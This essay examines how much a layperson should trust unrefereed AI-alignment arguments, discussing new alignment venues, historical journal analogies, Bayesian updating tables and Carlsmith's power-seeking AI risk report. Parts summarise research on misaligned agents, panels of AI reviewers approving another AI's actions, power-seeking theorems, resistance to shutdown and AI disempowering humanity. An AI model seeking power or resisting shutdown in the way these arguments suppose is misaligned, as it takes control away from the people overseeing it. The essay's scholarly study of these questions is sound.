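An author who posts openly and answers comments has submitted the reasoning to scrutiny, provided that competent people worked through it. The premises have faced scrutiny only if someone who rejects them took part. Such critics do sometimes take part, as when William MacAskill posted his critique of functional decision theory on LessWrong, where the theory had many supporters, and got detailed replies. But he already knew the community and cared about AI risk. A machine-learning researcher who thinks the whole subject is misguided has little reason to spend a weekend criticising a forum post, whereas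 an editor could at least ask that person for a report.

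## New alignment venues as a test of both accounts

An editor can ask a sceptic to review a paper only if someone submits it. Since 2024, three new venues have given alignment researchers more chances to submit: the Proceedings of ILIAD, a special track at the AAAI conference and the Alignment Journal. We should expect many authors to submit now if they left their work unrefereed mainly because no venue fitted it, but to hold back if they were avoiding scrutiny.

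Venues run by sympathetic people can't test every form of the evasion account. Authors who know of a flaw in their argument should fear any competent referee, perhaps a friendly specialist most of all, because the specialist knows where to look. But authors who prefer readers who share their premises would gladly submit to a journal run by such readers. Many submissions would therefore be evidence against the claim that authors are hiding flaws, but not against the milder claim that they choose a friendly audience.

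### Two early trials

ILIAD is a series of conferences on the mathematics of alignment. About 120 people attended the first one, in Berkeley in 2024, and the organisers asked for papers partly to find out whether anyone would send them. Proceedings of ILIAD, their 2025 progress report, says they had been most uncertain about how many submissions they would receive, and that the number was "sufficient". They published nine workshop papers.

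They didn't say how many papers they received for that issue. Elsewhere in the report they describe the Proceedings as small, with about 25 submissions, which could be the first issue's total or the number they expected for the second. If it was the first issue's total, they accepted about 36%, and there was roughly one submission for every five people at the conference. That would be a respectable number for a new publication with no prestige.

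By the organisers' own account, the reviewing was poor. They gave each submitting author two papers at random, so people often reviewed work outside their expertise. The organisers also found it hard to apply a consistent standard, and the issue took more than eight months. Acceptance is therefore weak evidence that a paper is sound. The submissions are slightly better evidence about motive, because the authors couldn't choose their reviewers. However, they were submitting workshop papers to people they had probably just met at a conference.

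For the second issue, which accompanied the ODYSSEY conference of August 2025, the organisers removed most of the obstacles that authors complain about. They accepted manuscripts in any format, including Microsoft Word, aimed to finish reviewing within two months, and let authors publish the same work elsewhere before or afterwards. They also preferred not to review papers on subjects that other journals already handled well, such as most interpretability research, so the Proceedings is a fairly direct test of demand from people without a venue. If many more authors submitted to the second issue than to the first, those obstacles had probably been part of the problem, though a year of publicity would also have increased submissions.

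The AAAI track was a more independent test because a large, established association ran it. AAAI (2025) listed superintelligence among the track's topics, along with others such as interpretability and governance. Reviewers were to ask whether a paper addressed a central alignment problem, engaged with earlier alignment research, offered a new method or analysis, and evaluated its approach well enough to prove its usefulness. A conceptual paper could offer a new analysis, but its author might struggle to meet the evaluation requirement, since it's hard to evaluate an argument about systems that don't exist yet.

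The whole conference sent 22,977 submissions to full review, according to a post by the Alignment Journal on AI in peer review, but that total isn't broken down by track. Even a count for the alignment track wouldn't be enough to help decide between the accounts, because it would include people who work on interpretability or robustness, who already had plenty of places to publish. We would need to know how many authors came from the forums.

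### How the Alignment Journal reviews papers

The Alignment Journal is the most ambitious of the three. It explained in September 2026 that its editors judge papers on correctness, insight and value. A correct paper must have valid proofs and sound arguments, and its author must state any serious caveats prominently, in the abstract if necessary. Insight means improving people's understanding of intelligent systems, so a higher benchmark score isn't enough. A valuable paper should be the most useful thing that at least some alignment researchers could read now.

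The demand for sound arguments is stricter than the standard of Wolfgang Schwarz, who would approve papers that didn't convince him. It will be hard to apply, because two referees can agree that a conclusion follows from its premises and still disagree about whether training gives AI systems stable hidden goals.

The journal's rule against weak position essays will keep many informal arguments about AI risk from reaching a referee. Someone who has written an essay on hidden goals would have to state the argument precisely enough for a critic to construct a counterexample. The editors also desk-reject surveys without deep synthesis, but they say they want more refutations of published results and more accounts of failed attempts to turn an idea into mathematics. A critic who finds a flaw in a well-known alignment argument could therefore publish the refutation in the same journal.

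The founders pay referees, which few journals do. In an earlier plan for the Alignment Journal, they suggested a starting rate of $100 plus $20 a page, doubled for an excellent report. A referee would earn another $100 for each week the report arrived before a four-week deadline, and $300 for writing a public summary of the review. For an excellent report on a 20-page paper, two weeks early and with the summary, the fee would be:

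*2 × ($100 + 20 × $20) + 2 × $100 + $300 = $1,500*

The founders expected reviewing to cost an average of about $3,000 a paper. They estimated that a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce, so reviewing would add between 1.5% and 6% to that cost. They also recognised that an editor who decides which reports are excellent could favour friends, and that outsiders might see payments to reviewers as one more way for researchers to collect charitable money. Some government employees can't accept payment.

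The public summary, which the founders first called a "reviewer abstract", appears beside each accepted paper. It describes the paper's strengths and weaknesses, its relation to earlier work and who would benefit from reading it. A layperson could learn much more from this than from acceptance alone. When the founders tried this at ODYSSEY, they expected quarrels between authors and reviewers but had very few. Under the plan, authors who can't accept the final wording may withdraw the paper, so readers may never see the harshest summaries.

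The plan also lets authors make a rejected paper's review discussion public if they think the discussion was unfair. The founders called this policy tentative, but it would give outsiders the kind of record that Elizabeth Anderson faulted climate dissenters for not producing.

### The first manuscripts

The journal took longer to open than its founders had hoped. In the comments on *An Alignment Journal Coming Soon*, they gave April 2026 as the earliest date for initial submissions. In September they were still inviting selected papers, and *The Alignment Journal* announces that the journal opened to everyone on 22 October.

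At that point, the Alignment Journal's homepage listed four manuscripts under review and no published papers. The editors wanted nine reviewers and had found three, and two of the manuscripts had none yet. It's too early to conclude much from this, but if reviewers remain scarce after a year of good pay and public advertising, that would support the complaint that few people are able and willing to judge the work.

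The four manuscripts probably came from the invitation stage, so they are weak evidence about what authors would do unprompted. It would help to know how many authors the editors invited and how many refused, because an author avoiding referees can ignore a journal's general call unnoticed but has to turn down a personal invitation.

"Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment" is closest to the older forum arguments. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in a 2009 essay that human values are fragile, meaning that a future shaped by goals only slightly different from ours could be worth almost nothing. The manuscript models a version of this fear mathematically. In the model, training guarantees that an agent's goals meet some test of closeness to human values, and the agent then optimises the world as hard as it can. The results give conditions under which an agent could pass the test and still cause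 a catastrophe. A referee can check whether the theorems follow, and then ask whether real training resembles the model.

"Delegating Authorization to Misaligned Agents" is about using a panel of AI reviewers to approve another AI's actions when no reviewer can be fully trusted. Suppose a manager cares equally about safety and cost. One reviewer cares only about safety and the other only about cost, so neither shares the manager's goals. If both honestly report that a proposal is no worse than the current plan, the manager can't lose by accepting it. If the manager overrules either reviewer, that guarantee no longer holds. The manuscript identifies exactly which panels are safe and how many objections each can tolerate.

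Both manuscripts are about AI systems with the wrong goals, but neither claims that such systems will take over. The third extends an earlier theorem about when an agent must contain a model of its environment, and a machine-learning conference might also have considered the paper. The fourth, "Superalignment Anti-Literature Review", discusses the limitations of 23 methods for controlling superintelligent AI. Whether the editors accept it will be a useful sign of how willing they are to publish arguments without theorems.

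### How independent the journal is

The eight senior editors are Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Vanessa Kosoy, Jan Kulveit, Seth Lazar, Daniel Murfet, Tim Rudner, Andrew Saxe and Benjamin Van Roy. Several belong to the alignment community. Kosoy was a research associate at MIRI, Murfet leads research at the alignment organisation Timaeus, and Kulveit co-wrote "Gradual Disempowerment". Others, such as Saxe, a theoretical neuroscientist at University College London, and Lazar, a philosopher, made their reputations outside it. Hadfield-Menell also co-chaired the AAAI alignment track, so the two venues aren't entirely separate tests.

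The journal's money comes mostly from people who already want alignment research to succeed. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors, paid for the first year, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund added more. NTT Research gave help in kind. Riedel and colleagues acknowledged that funders would naturally influence how the journal developed. One founder thought money from AI companies wasn't worth the risk of bias, but would consider personal donations from their employees.

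The senior editors, not the funders, decide which papers to accept. Advisers who agree to act as ombudsman can hear complaints against the editors. Three of the seven advisers work or have worked on alignment at Google DeepMind or OpenAI and are also respected outside the field: the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, the AI theorist Marcus Hutter and the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026. Their reputations could suffer if the journal publishes nonsense, though advisers don't normally handle papers.

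These arrangements are enough for the journal's papers to count as refereed if the referees are independent of the authors. The referees may not be as diverse as Anderson would like, though. The journal judges a paper's value by what alignment researchers would find useful, so insiders will largely decide which questions matter. An outside logician could reject a faulty proof, but the editors might not ask for a review from someone who thinks the whole subject is misguided.

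That person could volunteer, since the journal posts manuscripts publicly and lets anyone nominate themselves as a reviewer. The editors assess each volunteer's expertise, and they also plan to use language models to find qualified people outside their own networks. A reader of the first announcement complained that it seemed to assume the worldview of LessWrong, and a founder answered that this was just how the team tended to talk. If the journal's calls for reviewers are written the same way, they will attract fewer sceptics.

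Specialists in other fields run their own journals without losing credibility. Reinforcement learning researchers did much the same in October 2026, when they opened their conference's journal to year-round submissions. The Reinforcement Learning Journal (2026) explained that conference deadlines forced organisers to assign reviewers by availability, not necessarily by expertise. So alignment researchers aren't making up an excuse when they say that conferences match papers with the wrong referees, since researchers in a field that conferences have accepted for decades say the same.

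### Intelligent design and econometrics

Other groups have founded journals after saying that the existing ones wouldn't give them a fair hearing. Advocates of intelligent design, the claim that an intelligent cause explains some features of living things better than natural selection, accused biology journals of prejudice and in 2002 launched *Progress in Complexity, Information, and Design*. The journal could publish an article with the approval of a single fellow of the society behind it.

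Three years later, the lack of refereed research became an issue in court. The school board in Dover, Pennsylvania, had required pupils to hear a statement presenting intelligent design as an alternative to evolution. In *Kitzmiller v. Dover Area School District* (2005), Judge John E. Jones III ruled the requirement unconstitutional and found that intelligent design isn't science. His main reasons were that intelligent design relies on supernatural causes, treats any gap in evolutionary theory as proof of design, and makes criticisms of evolution that scientists have refuted. He added that no peer-reviewed research supported it.

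The board's chief scientific witness, the biochemist Michael Behe, admitted that no refereed article used experiments or calculations to explain in detail how any biological system had been designed. Behe had co-written a refereed paper on protein evolution, but the judge noted that it didn't mention intelligent design. Referees had approved a narrower claim than the one the paper's supporters wanted to defend, and the same can happen with theorems about power-seeking AI.

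Supporters of intelligent design started another journal, *BIO-Complexity*, in 2010. It has published only a handful of papers a year, and biologists have generally not taken up its results. If prejudiced editors had been holding back a large body of sound research, that research should have appeared once its authors had their own journal.

Econometrics, the use of mathematics and statistics to study the economy, is a contrasting case. In the 1920s, economists who relied heavily on mathematics had trouble publishing in the usual journals, whose readers mostly couldn't follow it. Ragnar Frisch, Irving Fisher and others founded the Econometric Society in 1930. Its journal, *Econometrica*, first appeared in 1933. Frisch edited it, and the investment adviser Alfred Cowles funded it.

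*Econometrica* therefore began much like the Alignment Journal, with committed insiders in charge and a wealthy sympathiser funding it. But in its first year it published a study by Cowles himself that found little sign of skill in stock market forecasters' predictions, an awkward result for anyone in his business. In 1939 John Maynard Keynes wrote a scathing review of Jan Tinbergen's statistical work on business cycles, and Tinbergen replied in the *Economic Journal*, which was not the econometricians' own journal. Keynes later served as president of the Econometric Society. Frisch and Tinbergen shared the first Nobel prize in economics in 1969, and *Econometrica* is now among the most prestigious journals in the subject.

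Econometricians and advocates of intelligent design both depended on money from sympathisers, so the source of funding doesn't explain why only the econometricians won acceptance. Econometricians produced methods that outsiders could use without joining a movement. A government statistician, for example, could estimate the demand for wheat and see whether the estimate held up the following year. Econometricians also published results that went against their own interests, and argued with serious opponents in journals they didn't control. The advocates of intelligent design had settled on their conclusion in advance and produced very little that working biologists could use.

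Two cases chosen with hindsight can't establish a rule, and alignment researchers start from a better position than proponents of intelligent design did, because referees at ICML, ICLR and NeurIPS have already accepted some alignment arguments. Still, the comparison suggests that if software engineers who doubt that AI will take over the world start using the theorem about reviewing panels, that would be better evidence of the journal's quality than praise from alignment researchers. Such evidence could take a long time to appear. Frisch's prize came thirty-six years after the first issue of *Econometrica*.

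### Results to look for

Who submits papers will be more informative than how many are submitted. University researchers who already publish at conferences could fill a specialist journal, but their submissions would not be evidence about the forum authors. A better test would follow people who, before 2026, had posted finished arguments on the Alignment Forum but had no refereed papers on the subject. If a good share of them submit within two or three years, that would support the venue-mismatch account, and more strongly if referees from outside the community found the papers mostly sound.

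The evasion account would gain support if these authors didn't submit even after personal invitations, especially if they had blamed the lack of a venue. The effort of submitting would be a weaker excuse, since the journal accepts papers in any format. But the journal is archival, so authors can't publish the same paper in another journal or conference. Academics who need a well-known venue on their record therefore have a legitimate reason to wait, though independent researchers have less reason to.

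Many forum authors might submit papers and receive reports that identify serious errors. In that case, they weren't avoiding scrutiny, but the lack of a venue had been protecting weak work. Their response to the reports would reveal more about their motives. Correcting the argument would reflect well on them. The clearest evidence of concealment would be withdrawing a paper because of a damaging report and then posting the same argument on a forum without mentioning the problem. Outsiders might never learn of this, because the review discussion is confidential unless a rejected paper's author releases it.

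If the same authors submit to the Alignment Journal but never to AAAI or a philosophy journal, even when a paper would suit those venues, they probably prefer a friendly audience. Submitting some papers to each kind of venue would count against this.

If the journal publishes nothing on a subject, that won't always be evidence that authors are evading scrutiny. An absence of essays on AI takeover, for example, may only mean that the journal's rule on position essays deterred people from submitting them. They could instead submit to a position paper track or to Philosophy of AI, an open-access journal that invites analytic work on AI from ethics to theoretical philosophy.

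Riedel and colleagues have promised to publish turnaround times, reviewers' workloads and authors' satisfaction. To test the two accounts, they would also need to publish how many papers they received, invited and rejected without review, and how many came from authors with no earlier refereed work in the field. The first year's figures will reflect the invitations and the publicity around the launch, so 2028 would be a better time to judge.

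## How much a layperson should update

It will take a couple of years to find out who submits to the new venues. Until then, people who come across unrefereed arguments about AI will have to decide how much the lack of refereeing should lower their confidence. They can work this out with elementary probability, but the answer depends heavily on what authors in the field usually do with their work.

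### Two fields with different habits

When a reader learns that nobody refereed an argument, how much their confidence in its soundness should change depends on the likelihood ratio. This is the share of sound arguments (those with true premises that support their conclusions) that go unrefereed, divided by the share of unsound arguments that do. If the ratio is 1, the reader's confidence should stay the same. The further the ratio falls below 1, the more their confidence should drop.

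The table shows this calculation for 1,000 arguments, 300 of them sound, in two imaginary fields. The percentages are illustrative, because nobody has measured them for AI risk.

| | Forum-based field | Journal-based field |
|---|---|---|
| Sound arguments that go unrefereed | 80% (240 of 300) | 10% (30 of 300) |
| Unsound arguments that go unrefereed | 95% (665 of 700) | 60% (420 of 700) |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.84 | 0.17 |
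| Chance that an unrefereed argument is sound | 240 ÷ 905 = 26.5% | 30 ÷ 450 = 6.7% |
| Chance that a refereed argument is sound | 60 ÷ 95 = 63% | 270 ÷ 550 = 49% |

In the journal-based field, nearly everyone with a sound argument gets it refereed, so an unrefereed argument probably failed review or was held back by its author. Most authors in the forum-based field don't get their work refereed whether it is good or bad, so the lack of refereeing is weak evidence about quality. A layperson who started with 30% confidence that a forum argument was sound should have lowered it only to 26.5%, but would have lowered it to about 7% by treating the forum like a journal-based field.

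Confidence in an unrefereed argument from the forum-based field should also fall only by a limited amount. Even if referees never passed an unsound argument, 240 sound arguments would go unrefereed along with all 700 unsound ones, so an unrefereed argument would still have a 240 ÷ 940, or 25.5%, chance of being sound. To justify a larger reduction, a critic has to show that sound arguments in the field usually get refereed, or learn more about the particular argument.

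Learning that an argument passed review has a much larger effect, raising the chance from 30% to 63% in the forum-based field. This is because so few arguments there get refereed. The two possible results have to average out to the starting figure:

*0.905 × 26.5% + 0.095 × 63% ≈ 30%*

So a discovery that the reader should have expected can't change much, but a rare one can.

The 63% may be too high, though, because referees miss a lot of errors. It is based on sound arguments being four times as likely as unsound ones to end up refereed. If 15% of unsound arguments ended up refereed instead of 5%, passing review would raise the chance that an argument is sound to only 36%.

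Older conceptual work on alignment is probably closer to the forum-based column, because the big conferences have published little of it. That could change as the new venues publish more. If most sound arguments go through a journal by 2030, a new argument that appears only on a forum should lose more credibility for it than a forum-only argument from 2015.

Readers usually care more about the conclusion than the argument, and a bad argument can have a true conclusion. Suppose the conclusion still has a 10% chance of being true if this argument fails. Before learning that the argument was not refereed, the reader should give the conclusion a probability of 30% + 70% × 10%, or 37%. Afterwards, the probability should be 34% in the forum-based field and 16% in the journal-based one.

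### The claim that referees approved

Peer review should raise confidence only in the claim that the referees read. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner et al., 2021) proved that most possible rewards favour keeping one's options open. It did not prove the popular claim that advanced AI will probably take power away from people. A follow-up, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli), noted that the earlier result was also limited to environments the agent can observe completely, unlike the real world.

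Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, explains how much more the popular claim requires than the theorem establishes. Power may help an agent achieve many different goals, but it doesn't follow that the agent will pursue power, let alone to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

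Thorstad also challenges the theorem itself with an example he calls Dreamland. In it, designers replace an agent's off state with a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it can only do things like count sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that for most rewards the agent does at least as well by going there, so designers would have an easy way to make it harmless. A defender could reply that an intelligent agent would notice that the states in Dreamland are all much alike and treat going there as little different from being off. But then we can no longer predict what the agent will do by counting its options, and the argument that it would resist being switched off depends on that method.

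Thorstad objects to the step from the proof to real AI systems, where most of the uncertainty was to begin with. His objections leave the proof intact. Suppose, again for illustration, that a reader is 90% sure of the theorem before review and 99% sure afterwards, and thinks there's a 30% chance that it applies to real systems if it's correct. Review then removes nearly all the doubt about the mathematics, but raises the chance that the popular argument works only from 27% to 29.7%.

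### When the reader knows why

A reader sometimes knows why an argument went unrefereed, or how its author responded to criticism. This can matter much more than the fact that it wasn't refereed. The next table, also with illustrative figures, shows how three discoveries would change a starting confidence of 30%.

| What the reader learns | How often this happens if the argument is sound | If it is unsound | 30% becomes |
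|---|---|---|---|
| An editor rejected it as out of scope | 20% | 22% | 28% |
| A referee's detailed report describes a serious error | 10% | 30% | 12.5% |
| The author keeps repeating the claim without answering a known refutation | 2% | 16% | 5% |

A rejection on scope, like the one Growiec and Prettner got from *Futures*, should lower a reader's confidence in the argument only slightly. It should lower it at all because some editors say "out of scope" to be polite about a paper they think is bad.

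A detailed negative report is more informative because a specialist has read the paper and described a fault that other people can look for. But only some faults affect whether a paper is right. Stuart Armstrong recalled some reviewers saying that his paper on anthropic reasoning wasn't important enough, which has almost no bearing on its correctness. Wolfgang Schwarz's complaint that a theorem didn't carry over to functional decision theory is more relevant, because the paper he reviewed relied on that theorem. Referees also make mistakes, so a reader should look for the author's reply before deciding how much to update.

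Repeating a claim without answering its refutation is an even worse sign, because someone with a sound argument can usually explain in a paragraph where the critic went wrong. But silence means much less if the author never saw the refutation, or answered the objection years ago and keeps getting new versions of it.

All three calculations start from 30%, not 26.5%. A desk-rejected paper wasn't refereed at that journal, so lowering confidence once for the lack of refereeing and again for the desk rejection counts much of the same evidence twice.

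### Motive and trust

An author's motive can't make an argument false, but it can matter to a layperson, depending on how much of the argument they have to take on the author's word.

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who contradict each other. He lists five kinds of evidence: the arguments the experts give, agreement from other experts, credentials and other appraisals of their expertise, their interests and biases, and their track records. Refereeing is one way of finding out what other experts think. Goldman notes that American courts treat refereeing in much the same way. In 1993 the Supreme Court included peer review among four criteria for admitting scientific testimony, none of them necessary or sufficient.

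Goldman distinguishes two ways in which an expert's argument can justify a novice's belief. Justification is direct if the novice has good reason to accept the premises and can see that they support the conclusion. It is indirect if the novice judges from how the experts argue which of them knows more. If one expert answers every point and the other never manages a rebuttal, for example, Goldman thinks the novice can reasonably treat this as a sign of the first expert's greater expertise, though not a conclusive one. He warns that quick, smooth answers can come from coaching.

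An author's motive for avoiding referees has no bearing on the justification a reader gets from checking the argument directly. A logician who has checked the derivation from Löb's theorem learns nothing more about its validity from hearing that its author was afraid of referees.

Indirect justification is different because it depends on the author's candour. A layperson has to trust that the author mentioned the strongest objections and described other people's work fairly. An author who avoided referees to protect a weak argument might well have left out those objections too. So evidence of a bad motive should lower a layperson's confidence in what they take on trust, but not in the steps that they or someone reliable has checked.

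Readers of most forum posts have no evidence about the author's motive. Guerrero points out in *Living with Ignorance* that someone can lack good grounds to trust an expert's sincerity without having good grounds to distrust it. Such a reader shouldn't take much on the author's word, but has no reason to accuse the author of anything.

Interests can affect conclusions even if everyone is sincere. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those funded by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. The companies may have mostly funded studies of drugs they expected to do well, but publication hadn't removed the difference. Many people who write about AI risk have jobs that depend on donors taking the danger seriously, and many who dismiss it have jobs that depend on selling AI, so it would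 be unfair for a novice to count such interests against only one side.

Goldman is more worried about a bias that a whole field shares. Researchers competing for money may get used to exaggerating how strong their evidence is, especially to outsiders, who will find this hard to detect. Refereeing by others in the field wouldn't necessarily help. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* takes a more pessimistic view than Goldman of whether novices can improve their judgement by assessing the experts. This pessimism seems most justified for questions like AI risk, where the experts haven't reached a consensus and few of them have a relevant track record.

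### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose a reader has 30% confidence in an argument and finds ten unrefereed forum posts that use it to defend the same conclusion. If the posts went unrefereed because everyone in that field posts on a forum, their lack of review is a single fact about the field, so the forum-based likelihood ratio of 0.84 applies only once. The reader's confidence should then fall to about 26.5%. Applying the ratio once for each post would count the same fact ten times and lower the figure to about 7%.

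Even that reduction may be a mistake, depending on where the 30% came from. A reader who based it on how often forum posts about AI turn out to be right has already allowed for the lack of refereeing, so the correct change is zero.

People make the same error when they count supporters. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Once a novice knows what the guru, X, thinks about a hypothesis H, a follower Y adds support only if Y is more likely to agree with X when H is true than when it's false:

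*P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) > P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false)*

A blind follower is certain to agree with a guru whether the guru is right or wrong, so the follower's agreement adds no evidence. The same is true of someone who copies the guru only 40% of the time, if they are just as likely to copy his mistakes as his insights. Someone who has read the guru's argument can still add evidence by studying his reasons and looking for objections, because they might then have disagreed if he had been wrong. Whether an argument appeared on a forum or in a journal, a layperson who sees many researchers endorse it should therefore ask how many of them checked it.

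Readers can also go wrong by forgetting how the evidence reached them. *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (2016) models readers who revise their beliefs correctly after each published test of a claim, except that they assume journals publish positive and negative results equally often. Suppose tests come out positive 80% of the time if the claim is true and 20% if it's false. A positive result is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it's false. But if journals publish every positive result and only a tenth of the negative ones, 98% of published tests will be positive if the claim is true and 71% if it's false, so a published positive result is only about 1.4 times as likely if the claim is true. A forum where people mostly share posts they agree with would have a similar effect.

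If an author shows that no competent venue existed, the lack of refereeing becomes uninformative, and the reader's confidence goes back up from 26.5% to 30%. It shouldn't go any higher, because explaining why evidence is missing doesn't supply that evidence. Rejection by journals could suggest that an idea was ahead of its time only if acceptance by those journals would count against it, since the two possibilities must average out to the starting figure. The flat-earthers whom Cormick and Edelsztein discuss make a similar mistake when they treat the scientific consensus against them as a sign of deception. Even if they were right about the deception, they would still need evidence that the Earth is flat.

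### Checking a real argument

In 2021 Joe Carlsmith, then a research analyst at Open Philanthropy, wrote a long report on whether AI systems that seek power could cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. No journal refereed it. He gave a probability for each of six premises, assuming the earlier ones were true. Open Philanthropy later had superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, do the same.

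| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| People will be able to build powerful AI agents at a reasonable cost | 65% | 80% |
| They will have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 90% |
| Aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive | 40% | 58% |
| Some misaligned agents will seek power in ways that do great damage | 65% | 25% |
| This will grow into the full disempowerment of humanity | 40% | 5% |
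| That would be an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |

Carlsmith's six probabilities multiply to about 5%, and in May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%. The superforecasters' probabilities multiply to 0.2%, but they gave 1% when asked directly for the overall probability.

A non-specialist could check the following things in an evening.

1. What exactly is the author claiming? Carlsmith's original conclusion was a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070, so anyone who cites him as showing that disaster is likely has changed the claim.
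2. Has anyone outside the author's circle read it closely? Open Philanthropy published twelve reviews. The reviewers included David Thorstad, who is sceptical of such arguments, and MIRI's Nate Soares, who thought that multiplying a chain of premises makes the risk look too small.
3. Does the author answer criticism? Carlsmith published replies alongside the reviews. He also explained why the superforecasters hadn't moved him much: he found their written arguments unpersuasive, and he doubted that their record extended to such distant questions.
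4. Who paid? Open Philanthropy employed Carlsmith, funds work on AI risk and chose the reviewers. Open Philanthropy also recommended a $231,000 contract for the superforecasters' review, which included forecasts on other AI questions. But it published the results even though they were less alarming than Carlsmith's.
5. Do the people who agree have reasons of their own? A reviewer who gives separate probabilities and explains them adds more than someone who just cites the report.
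6. Does anyone have a relevant track record? Goldman's example is an eclipse predicted for Santa Fe in 2130, which only an expert can work out today but which anyone there will be able to check on the day. Nobody can check Carlsmith's overall forecast for decades, and the superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on questions with much earlier answers.
7. Has the argument been through a stricter process since? Carlsmith, in *Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI (shorter version)*, condensed the report for a collection from Oxford University Press. A book chapter isn't a refereed journal article, but Thorstad was one of the book's editors, so a leading critic helped to publish it.

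Once a layperson has made these checks, the 2021 report's lack of journal refereeing should hardly affect their confidence. A referee's verdict would have been useful mainly for showing what competent critics thought, and the reviews show that directly. The reviews are a better reason for caution, because careful readers of the same argument reached very different figures.

The total in the table is the product of six figures, so the ratio between two estimates matters more than the difference. The ratio is largest for the premise that damage by power-seeking systems would grow into the disempowerment of everyone, so that premise is the one to look at next. Carlsmith thought it eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. If he had used their figure for it and kept his other five, his total would have been about 0.6% instead of 5%.
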